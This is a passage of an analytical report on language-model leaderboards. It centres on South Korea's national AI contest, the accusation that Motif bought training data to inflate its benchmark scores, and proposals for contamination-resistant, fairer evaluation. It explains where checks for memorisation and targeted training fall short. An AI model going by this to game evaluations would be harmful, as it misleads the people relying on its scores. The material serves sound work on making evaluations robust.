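| Weight of the index | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (actual) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| 30% | 68.2 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| 40% | 63.4 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
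| 50% | 58.7 | 59.0 | 56.3 | 59.6 |

Motif would have come first at about 47% or higher. It would have finished last at 25%, third at 40% and first at 50%, and a contest organiser could choose any of these three figures without seeming unreasonable.

The result also depends on which parts of the evaluation lose points to make room for the index. If the ministry had dropped NIA's tests and given all 40 benchmark points to the index, LG would have had 60.8 points and Motif 60.2. Motif would still have been eliminated, even with the index weighted at 40%, because the expert and user evaluations, where it did badly, would have kept their full weight.

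None of this shows that 25% was wrong. Motif would have come last at any weight in the range Lee Seung-hyun recommends. But the result depended on a judgment about what a national model is for, and more accurate testing would not have removed the need for that judgment.

The weights also determine how much a team can gain by training for the index. Each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point, so a team that raised its index score by 10 would have gained 2.5 contest points, more than the 1.6 that separated first place from third. If such training inflated Motif's index score by 10 points, it did not improve Motif's rank, because Motif still finished last.

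### The AfterQuery purchase

AfterQuery, an American data company, tests models on benchmarks to find their weak areas, then sells data and training methods to improve them. 서 reports that AfterQuery approached teams in the contest around July 2026, when a large machine-learning conference took place in South Korea, and told them its data and methods could raise scores on particular benchmarks.

In August, AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3, the model Motif entered. It highlighted the model's results on four benchmarks. The current index includes two of them, τ³-Banking (handling bank customers' requests) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). An earlier version included a third, according to 서.

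Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the company had bought the data to raise its benchmark scores. He argued that a generally useful model has to handle many kinds of agent task and needs data to learn them, and that if its score then rises by a point or two, it does so because the model has become a better agent. Others in the industry replied that Motif should publish how it used the data and how its scores changed, whatever its intentions. One of them pointed out that SK Telecom had openly included a data company in its team.

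Lim's defence is plausible. Practice on varied agent tasks may well make a model better at agent tasks in general, and nothing suggests that AfterQuery sold the test questions themselves. But Lim could give the same explanation if the training had mostly helped with tasks that closely resemble those in the index. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, or Motif's scores before and after it used the data, would show the difference.

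The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, meaning training that fits a model too closely to particular test questions. According to 안, the ministry concluded that the competition had been fair and did not adjust any scores.

A few days before the results, Artificial Analysis had described its methods in a statement to 김 for *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"* (2026). It examines models' answers, written reasoning, logs of their actions and the pattern of their scores. It also uses some of its own tests and regularly changes the tests, weights and scoring. The company considers it normal to use benchmarks to find and fix a model's weaknesses, but warns against training that only raises a score. It didn't say whether it had caught a developer doing this, or what it would do if it did.

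Artificial Analysis sees a model's output but not its training data, so its checks might catch memorised answers but are much less likely to catch training on similar tasks. Motif was accused of the latter, and the reply was mainly about memorisation. The finding is therefore decent evidence that Motif didn't train on the test questions, but little evidence against the accusation itself.

Artificial Analysis also has a commercial interest in its index looking trustworthy, and Lee Seung-hyun notes that it sells custom benchmarking. There is no sign that this affected its answer.

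### Why the measures disagreed

Motif led comfortably on the index but came last on every other part. At least three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

**Targeted training.** Motif's training may have targeted the index without making the model much more useful. The purchase from AfterQuery makes this more likely, as does Motif's large lead on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 74.9.

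But Motif also did well on tests that AfterQuery did not advertise. Kim lists relatively high scores on six measures, including long documents, factual knowledge and very hard academic questions. If each of the two advertised tests makes up half of its group in the index, together they count for 29% of the total. Training would then have had to raise both scores by about 34 points to explain Motif's whole 10-point lead over Upstage. LLM-jp found with jaster that gains of that size are possible on a narrow type of question, but here training would have had to work that well on both tests. Targeted training seems more likely to explain part of the lead, if any, than all of it.

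The index tests models only in English, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at Korean. Poor Korean would also explain the low marks from Korean users. Whether or not it explains Motif's results, testing only in English is a serious weakness in a measure that counted for a quarter of a Korean contest.

The totals from NIA's tests don't settle this, because Korean was only one of eight areas. Motif came last with 702.8 points before conversion, just behind LG with 705.8 and 26 points behind SK Telecom. If each area was worth 100 points, Motif's model could have been 26 points worse than SK Telecom's in Korean and equal in the other seven, or about 3 points worse in all eight. People who cite Motif's last place as proof of weak Korean are therefore reading too much into it.

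NIA's tests also have faults. All four teams earned between 85% and 89% of the points, which leaves little room to separate them. Converting the scores to a 15-point scale also moved first place from Upstage to SK Telecom, so the eight areas evidently didn't count equally.

The opposition member Kim Jang-kyom criticised the maths questions in parliament, saying that the contractor had built the set in four months and that only two of its researchers had reviewed it. The two compared the question writers' answers with those of AI models and did not solve the problems themselves. *독파모 수학 시험지 부실 지적…NIA "외부 검증 마쳐"* (이, 2026) reports that an outside body then checked a sample and found faults in about 5% of it. NIA's head replied that professors and a separate quality-control body had since checked every question.

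If maths made up an eighth of NIA's 15 points and 5% of the maths questions were faulty, the faulty questions were worth about 0.1 points in total. That is enough to swap LG and Motif on NIA's tests, but not to save Motif, which had a gap of 3.2 points to close.

The index may have rated Motif's model more accurately than the experts and users did. Motif suspected that users gave higher marks to companies they knew. The users saw the developers' names, but nobody has measured how much this influenced their marks.

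Chance can't explain the users' verdict. They gave marks from 1 to 5:

| Average mark | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 AI professionals | 3.86 | 3.59 | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| 185 members of the public | 3.77 | 3.65 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

If marks typically vary by about one point from person to person, the standard error of a team's average mark is 0.14 for the professionals and 0.07 for the public. Motif was at least 0.79 points behind every other team on both panels, but the differences between LG and SK Telecom could easily be due to chance.

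Bias is harder to rule out. One mark was worth five contest points across the two panels, so Motif needed another 0.64 of a mark from each panel to catch LG overall. Its marks were about 0.95 below LG's, so a preference for familiar names would have to explain two thirds of that gap to have put LG ahead. That seems like a lot, especially as Upstage is also a start-up and came close to LG. But Upstage is better established than Motif, so its result doesn't settle whether the panels favoured familiar names.

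The users may also have been judging the websites, since they tried each model on one that its team had built. A slow or confusing website would lower a model's marks, and a polished one would raise them. 서 reports that Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, has called for evaluators to separate the model from the interface and tools around it, and to record exactly which version they tested.

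The expert panel's ten members read the teams' documents and questioned the teams over about five days. The ministry dropped each team's highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest. Some experts rated Motif highly. Lee Seung-hyun, who otherwise defends the contest's design, thinks ten people are too few to decide 35 points and that nobody could reproduce their reasoning. The panel also judged more than the model, because 15 of the 35 points were for a team's wider effects and planned contributions. A small start-up could reasonably score lower on these without having a worse model.

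Judging by these figures, Motif's model was strong at agent tasks and coding in English, but people didn't enjoy using it. To distinguish between the three explanations, the ministry could have asked new users to compare the same models on one website with the names hidden, and tested the models on unfamiliar tasks in Korean.

### Which premises the contest supports

The contest supports the claim that developers gain from rank. Each surviving team won costly computing power, and the ministry found that even a first place in one part of the January round brought extra recognition. Officials benefit as well. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* (이, 2026) reports that NIPA's head, Park Yun-kyu, has cited outside recognition of the models as a sign of the programme's success, while conceding that some people doubt the value of a benchmark company's certificate. A body that runs a contest and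 also quotes its scores has less reason to look for inflated scores.

There is much less evidence that raising a rank is cheaper than raising ability. AfterQuery evidently thought it could sell higher scores, and a representative of one surviving team said that even a fairly small model can gain by concentrating on particular benchmarks. But AfterQuery's sales pitch does not prove that it could raise scores, and the representative works for one of Motif's competitors. Nobody can compare the costs without knowing what Motif paid, how much its index score rose and what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

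The contest partly supports the claim that operators can't tell the difference. Artificial Analysis couldn't have done so from answers alone, for the same reasons that detection is difficult on any leaderboard. The ministry was in a stronger position, because a government that hands out chips can demand to see training data in return. In January its experts had read training logs to decide whether models were independent, and it had removed Naver partly on that basis. In August it relied mainly on the reply from Artificial Analysis, along with its own expert review, so its failure to settle the question was partly a choice.

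The evidence doesn't prove that competition pushed scores up faster than ability. The only team that faced a specific accusation lost. The other teams may also have trained for the index, and their lower scores don't rule this out. The tests changed between rounds, and there was no similar group of developers without a prize for comparison.

Motif's defeat shows that a mixed scoring system can limit the value of a high benchmark score. If the ministry had used the index alone, every team would probably have trained for it in the next round, as Lee Seung-hyun warns. But teams can also work on the other parts of a mixed score by polishing their websites for the users and writing more persuasive plans for the experts, and neither makes a model better at Korean.

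Rewards can also distort measurement by giving teams a reason to push for rules that favour them. After the August round, companies in the contest said that benchmarks should count for less. All three remaining teams had scored far below Motif on the index but had done better with human evaluators, so a lower benchmark weight would have helped them in that round. The companies may be right, but the ministry negotiates the rules with the teams that will be evaluated under them.

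### The third round

ZDNet Korea reported on November 3 that the three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and that the ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February. The ministry had not published the full rules by late November. NIPA said on November 26 that it would keep the overall structure of the earlier rounds, examine the models in more depth in the expert review and make the user tests fairer. It has not announced how many points each part will be worth.

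In August, the ministry said it would set a "moving target", adjusting the goals and criteria with the teams as the technology changes. The advantage is that developers can't spend a year training for tests that the ministry may replace. But the teams help choose the new tests and will know them before the evaluation. Lee Seung-hyun adds that when officials explain such flexibility only afterwards, losing teams may see it as an abuse of discretion.

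Blind testing is the main change under discussion. The ministry has shown users the developers' names since the first round, arguing that users can identify a model by asking it questions. Some teams replied that imperfect blinding is still better than telling everyone at the start. The teams have the better argument, because some users would never try to identify a model, and the ministry could ask the rest whether they had guessed and compare the marks given by those who had and those who had not.

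By early November, the ministry and the teams were discussing a plan to hide both company and model names. One person in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the decision was leaning that way. Three weeks later, NIPA would not confirm the plan and said only that it was working on a system that would let users judge neutrally.

On November 20, the Telecommunications Technology Association, which helps to run the evaluation, reissued a tender for computers to run a separate "blind capability pre-evaluation" of the models. According to ZDNet Korea, the supplier must keep the test set and the models' parameters on a closed network in South Korea, without internet access, and delete them afterwards. It can't use a cloud service that belongs to one of the teams or its affiliates.

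The tender doesn't specify what will be blind, but the security rules suggest that the aim is mainly to hide the questions from developers, rather than the developers' names from users. If the association runs the models on machines it rents, it avoids the weakness in BALSAM's arrangement, where the questions go to a developer's server, but teams could still practise on similar tasks. The contract ends on December 31, a month before the teams finish their models, so the evaluation can only be a trial or a test of earlier versions.

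Hiding the names could matter more in this round than in the last. The ministry expects to keep two of the three teams, and in August only 0.9 points separated second place from third. If users' scores still count for 25 points, users could close a gap that size by favouring a familiar company by less than a fifth of a mark. Four extra points on the index would also close it, if the index keeps its weight.

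## What sound practice would look like

Most faults in language leaderboards have known remedies, and some take almost no effort. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, found that benchmark developers often leave out even simple ones.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, such as how the benchmark's developers chose the test questions.

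Only 16.0% of the papers gave any estimate of uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages are a bit rough, because two experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

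Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies them to a language leaderboard:

| Recommendation | What an operator could do |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | State which dialects and scripts "Arabic" or "Hindi" includes |
| Measure only that | Check that answer format isn't deciding the score |
| Choose representative questions | Start from what users need, not from which exams are online |
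| Admit the limits of reused material | Name the original tests and how they reached the new language |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions back |
| Use statistics | Print an interval next to every score |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether models fail at the language or at something else |
| Justify the test | Show that scores predict success in real use |

The review didn't test whether benchmarks that follow this advice rank models better. The advice is for people who write tests, but a leaderboard also needs rules for entrants and operators, since even a perfect set of questions wouldn't stop a developer from entering 27 versions of a model.

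### Keeping questions secret and open to checks

Hiding a benchmark's questions stops models from memorising them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) suggests keeping the questions secret but publishing the test's design. Its example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose operator keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

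They would also hide the rule that combines the scores. In one economic model they cite, people spread their effort more widely if they know the organiser will choose at random between two sets of weights. A random choice would be hard to defend in a contest with a large prize. If South Korea's ministry had chosen at random between a 25% and a 40% weight for the index, chance would have decided whether Motif or LG lost its computing power.

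**Staged release.** *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes that the operator replace a fixed share of the questions each round and release the old ones. SB Intuitions' writers produced 7 to 10 questions a day for their Japanese test. At that pace, replacing a quarter of a 2,000-question test would take 50 to 71 person-days, compared with 200 to 286 for the whole test. However, outsiders find faults only after the questions have affected a ranking, and a question that leaks in its first round can stay in the test for three more rounds.

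The operator can also publish a hash of the hidden test before testing any models. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. Once the operator releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody swapped them. This takes almost no effort, but it can't show that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them.

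*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional exam in which separate groups set the rules, choose the questions, run the models and write the report. Developers submit a final version before the organisers reveal anything, including the types of task, and the organisers publish the questions and code afterwards. Keeping the task types secret matters because developers can practise for a hidden test if they know its format, as Korean developers probably did on the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard.

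Cruz and Aji had not tried the plan when they published it, and they acknowledge that it depends on trustworthy organisers and on good question writers who are willing to work in secret. The plan gives the strongest protection only if the organisers run the models themselves, because otherwise the questions have to go to the developers' servers.

**Randomised answers.** In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to publish a whole test without giving away the true answers. Each question has several correct answers, and the operator picks only one at random for the published key.

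A leaderboard operator can test whether a model has seen the answer key by writing questions with two correct answers and choosing one at random for the key. For example, "How many syllable blocks does 대한민국 have? Add either 1 or 2 to your answer" can be answered with 5 or 6, because the word has four blocks. The operator tosses a coin and puts only 6 in the key, so a model that knows the answer has an even chance of matching it. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always answers correctly should score about 50%. It would score above 53.1% by chance only about one time in 40, so a model that scores 60% has almost certainly seen the key.

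A weaker model can be contaminated and still score below this ceiling. If it can answer 60% of the questions, it should score about 30%, and memorising a tenth of the key would raise this only to 37%. The operator can still detect the contamination with a private list of all the correct answers. About half of an uncontaminated model's correct answers should match the published key. The contaminated model would give about 640 correct answers and match the key on 370 of them, or 58%, which is well above what chance would normally produce.

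Randomised answers make rankings much less precise if the operator scores models with the published key. Confirming a 4-point difference in ability would take about 4,400 questions instead of 480, assuming the models disagree on 20% of the questions and choose independently between correct answers. Scoring with the private list avoids this, but outsiders can't reproduce the ranking. Randomising answers also can't detect practice on similar questions, and it doesn't suit essays or conversations.

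A related proposal, *Hashmarks*, publishes questions with hashed answers. That wouldn't protect a multiple-choice test, because anyone could hash all four options and see which one matches.

Having an outside party hold the questions seems best for a contest with a large prize, since it protects the questions beforehand and lets everybody check them afterwards. Randomised answers are more useful for a public leaderboard whose organisers can't afford new questions every year.

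Some protections are easy for any operator to add. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends holding back a random part of a test when it first comes out. This avoids the usual problem that questions written later may be harder than the old ones. Suppose an operator publishes 1,800 of 2,400 questions and holds back the other 600. If a model gets about 80% right and does 4 points better on the published questions, it has probably seen some of them. When researchers later wrote a fresh counterpart to the maths test GSM8K, some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, according to Cruz and Aji.

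*Excess Separability* also recommends a canary, a unique string of characters that developers can filter out of their training data and auditors can search for. ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, the sources of many translated tests, don't have one. A translator could easily leave out a source test's canary, so each translation should have its own. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* suggests encrypting published test files, which prevents accidental copying but won't stop a developer who wants the questions.

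### Comparing scores when the test changes

Contamination checks can find only past leaks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a test clean today may appear in a later web crawl. Operators therefore have to change their questions, but then a higher score may just mean that the new test is easier.

Educational testing solves this with anchor questions, which appear in both the old test and the new one. Here is an invented example with 400 anchors:

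| | Whole test | Anchor questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model on the 2026 test | 70% | 68% |
| 2027 model on the 2027 test | 70% | 74% |

The new model did 6 points better on the same 400 questions even though the totals show no progress, so the rest of the 2027 test was probably harder. If only one of the two models is right on 20% of those 400 questions, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 10 points.

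To put all the questions on one scale, an operator can use item response theory. It resembles the formula behind Arena's ratings, with questions in place of opposing models. The version in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) is usually written as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With four options (c = 0.25) and a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit better has an 80% chance. The operator keeps the anchors' values of a, b and c fixed and estimates the new questions' values on the same scale.

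An operator can also link the two years' tests by running last year's models on the new one. If their scores fall from 70% to 64%, the new test is about 6 points harder for models at that level. This method requires computing time and continued access to the older models, but the tests don't need to share any questions.

Leaks make both methods overstate progress. If 10% of the anchors leak and the 2027 model memorises them, its anchor score rises by about 3 points, which looks like progress. If last year's models had memorised parts of the old test, their scores fall further on the new one, which makes the new test look harder than it is and the new models look better than they are. A national programme has little reason to object to either error, so the operator should keep the anchors secret and replace some of them each year.

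### Bands and profiles

A single rank is easy to use, but it hides ties. An operator could list teams as tied when chance could explain the gap between their totals. In South Korea's August results, for example, each total included marks from 234 users (49 professionals and 185 members of the public) and ten experts, and a different group would have given slightly different marks. Suppose the users' marks typically vary by one point out of 5 and the experts' by two points out of 35. Two teams' totals would then have to differ by about 2.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

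| Team | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 1 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 1 |
| LG | 69.0 | 1 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 2 |

The figure for how much the experts' scores vary is a guess, and the true margin of error may be smaller because the same people marked every team. But on these assumptions, the panels were large enough to separate Motif from the other three teams but not to rank those three.

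Models can't always be sorted into separate bands, because a model can tie with the one above it and the one below it even though those two clearly differ. Giving each model a range of ranks, as Arena does, avoids this problem.

A profile shows a separate score for each skill in each dialect. A Moroccan user could see from it, for instance, that Hala understands dialect better than ALLaM but rarely writes it. But a profile needs many questions. One covering five dialects and three skills has 15 scores, and writing 500 separate questions for each would take 750 to 1,070 person-days. Translating the same questions into each dialect takes less work and makes the dialects easier to compare.

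Officials will still want to know which model won. A leaderboard operator can give them one overall score and require a minimum score in each part of the test, as Korean licensing exams do. Excellent standard Arabic could then not make up for very poor Moroccan Arabic.

### Proposals for South Korea's third round

After the August round, 서 collected proposals from four Korean academics. They wanted the ministry to rely less on any one benchmark or to define usability more clearly, but they differed on what should count instead.

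Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wants a national model to be reasonably intelligent and to suit Korean manufacturing, language, culture and security. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University recommends several outside benchmarks covering reasoning, coding and agent tasks, because a good model should do well on any test. Lee Seung-hyun would measure response times, running costs, how well a model works with other software, and results from trials in industry and government. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants specific targets set in advance so that companies can prepare for them and accept the result.

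Kim's proposal conflicts with the ministry's plan for a moving target, and partly with Cruz and Aji's plan to keep the types of task secret. A reasonable compromise is to announce the goal and hide the tasks. The ministry could say that models must help people complete government forms, for example, without revealing which forms.

Ahn and Lee disagree most clearly about Motif's index score. In *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* (2026), Ahn notes that the four teams averaged 87% of the available points on the state agency's tests but only 38% on the index. Ahn takes this as a sign that Korean models do well on familiar tests and badly on unfamiliar ones, which makes Motif's high score on a recently revised index more impressive. To counter benchmaxxing, Ahn suggests changing the test and measuring again.

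In *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026), Lee treats the same score as evidence of potential that Motif still had to prove with real users. Lee later argued that stable tool use and recovery from errors are technical abilities that people notice only when they use a model. Ahn thinks Motif's model was capable but not yet a finished product.

Testing the models again is a good idea, but the gap between 87% and 38% is weak evidence that the index was unfamiliar to them, because it may just be harder. The news of Motif's purchase from AfterQuery, which came a week after Ahn wrote, also makes the index a less convincing example of an unfamiliar test.

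Despite this disagreement, Ahn thinks the ministry's decision was defensible because the contest was really a form of procurement, in which the government was choosing organisations that could run a national model for years. But Ahn warns that awarding points for a model's wider use can distort behaviour. Upstage agreed to buy the operator of the web portal Daum, partly to spread its model, and the expert reviewers counted the plan in its favour. Upstage probably had other reasons too, including its planned stock market listing. Still, a developer's use of its model on its own portal is weaker evidence of quality than another company's decision to use it.

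### A specification for allocating computing power

Suppose a government has three teams and enough computing for two, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) each. The following rules would deal with most of the problems that arose in South Korea:

| Rule | Rough cost | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has no competing model | Little money, but independent experts are scarce | Artificial Analysis sells custom testing but ranks other companies' models |
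| Each team registers one entry | Almost nothing | SILMA allows one a month |
| Writers produce 2,400 new native questions | 240–343 person-days, plus checking | AraGen has replaced its questions twice |
| Teams disclose purchased training data | Staff time and some trade secrets | LLM-jp discloses its data voluntarily |
| Users complete tasks without seeing names | About 500 paid hours | Arena and Indic LLM-Arena hide names but collect votes |
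| The government fixes the weights in advance | Less flexibility | South Korea's August round |
| The rules say what happens in a tie | Possibly less computing for each winner | EuroEval gives statistically tied models the same rank score |

The government would first publish the weights, for example 45% for the new questions, 35% for the user tasks and 20% for an outside index, which is within Lee's suggested range for the index. Experts would check that each team followed the rules but award no points. The government could also reward business plans, but it should then say that it is choosing a supplier, not ranking models.

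An exam board would be a good operator because it already knows how to write questions directly in the language and keep them secret. Its question writers would have no ties to the competing teams. If the board uses models to filter out easy questions, it should not use the contestants' own, because that could bias the selection. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) shows one way to avoid this bias. It splits the companies into two groups and uses each group's answers to choose the questions for scoring the other group.

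The board should also check its questions carefully, since even a few faulty ones matter when scores are high. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original version, the two made the same number.

Each team and its partners would then jointly submit one frozen model, which the board would run on the board's own machines. The team could still try hundreds of versions privately, but it couldn't pick the one that happened to do best on the contest's questions. A one-off contest doesn't need the Ladder, which is for repeated entries. Afterwards the board would publish the questions and every model's answers, as TII does with the answers for QIMMA.

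The disclosure rule would have required Motif to name AfterQuery, describe the data and report scores from before and after using it. The board could then test the model on agent tasks unlike those in the data. *돈으로 사는 벤치마크 점수…AI 성능평가 공정성 우려* (남, 2026) reports concern that companies can buy high scores with expensive datasets. But the rule should also cover practice material that a team makes itself. Otherwise it would mainly burden start-ups, because a large company can produce the same material in-house.

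South Korea already recruits users fairly well. According to 안, about 1,400 people applied for the August public panel, and the ministry drew 200 at random and checked them for conflicts of interest. In the proposed contest, 200 users would each try five tasks with each of the three models. They would use the models on the same website with the models' names hidden, as South Korea is considering for its third round. The main result would be the share of tasks they completed correctly. At ten minutes per attempt, the 3,000 attempts would take 500 hours, and paying users 20,000 won an hour would cost 10 million won.

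Even this contest would probably leave teams about 2 points apart tied. Separating them through more testing would take many more people. On the assumptions used for the bands, confirming August's 0.9-point gap between second and third place would have taken nearly six times as many experts and users.

The rules could instead let tied teams share the computing. If one team is clearly ahead and the other two tie, the leader would get computing worth 40 billion won and the others would get 20 billion won's worth each. Smaller shares may leave each team with a weaker model, so a government that needs exactly two winners should name a tie-breaker in advance, such as the score on the user tasks. A tie-breaker is somewhat arbitrary, but no team could claim that officials chose it to suit a favourite.

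These measures cost little compared with the prize. Even at $50 per question, ten times what the LG-led team spent per question on its licensing exams, 2,400 questions would cost $120,000, or 0.4% of the value of one team's computing.

### What small languages can afford

For small languages, the main shortage is often of qualified people. The planned leaderboard for two Namibian languages will have a hidden test of 180 items. Holding back a quarter of them to check for leaks would leave 135 and raise the smallest detectable gap between two models from 6.5 to 7.4 points. Replacing the questions every year and having a separate organisation guard them would be harder still, because the few people qualified to write the questions may also be building the models.

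India could probably pay for a 2,400-question test in each of its 120 or so languages, but writing the questions would take at least 28,800 person-days, or a year's work for about 130 people.

Canaries, hashes, error intervals and a limit of one entry per team need almost no resources in any language. A regional body could also keep hidden tests for several languages and run the models on shared machines. Volunteers can help where speakers are enthusiastic, as the Basque project showed. But an operator with only 180 questions should publish results in bands and name a winner only if one model is far ahead.
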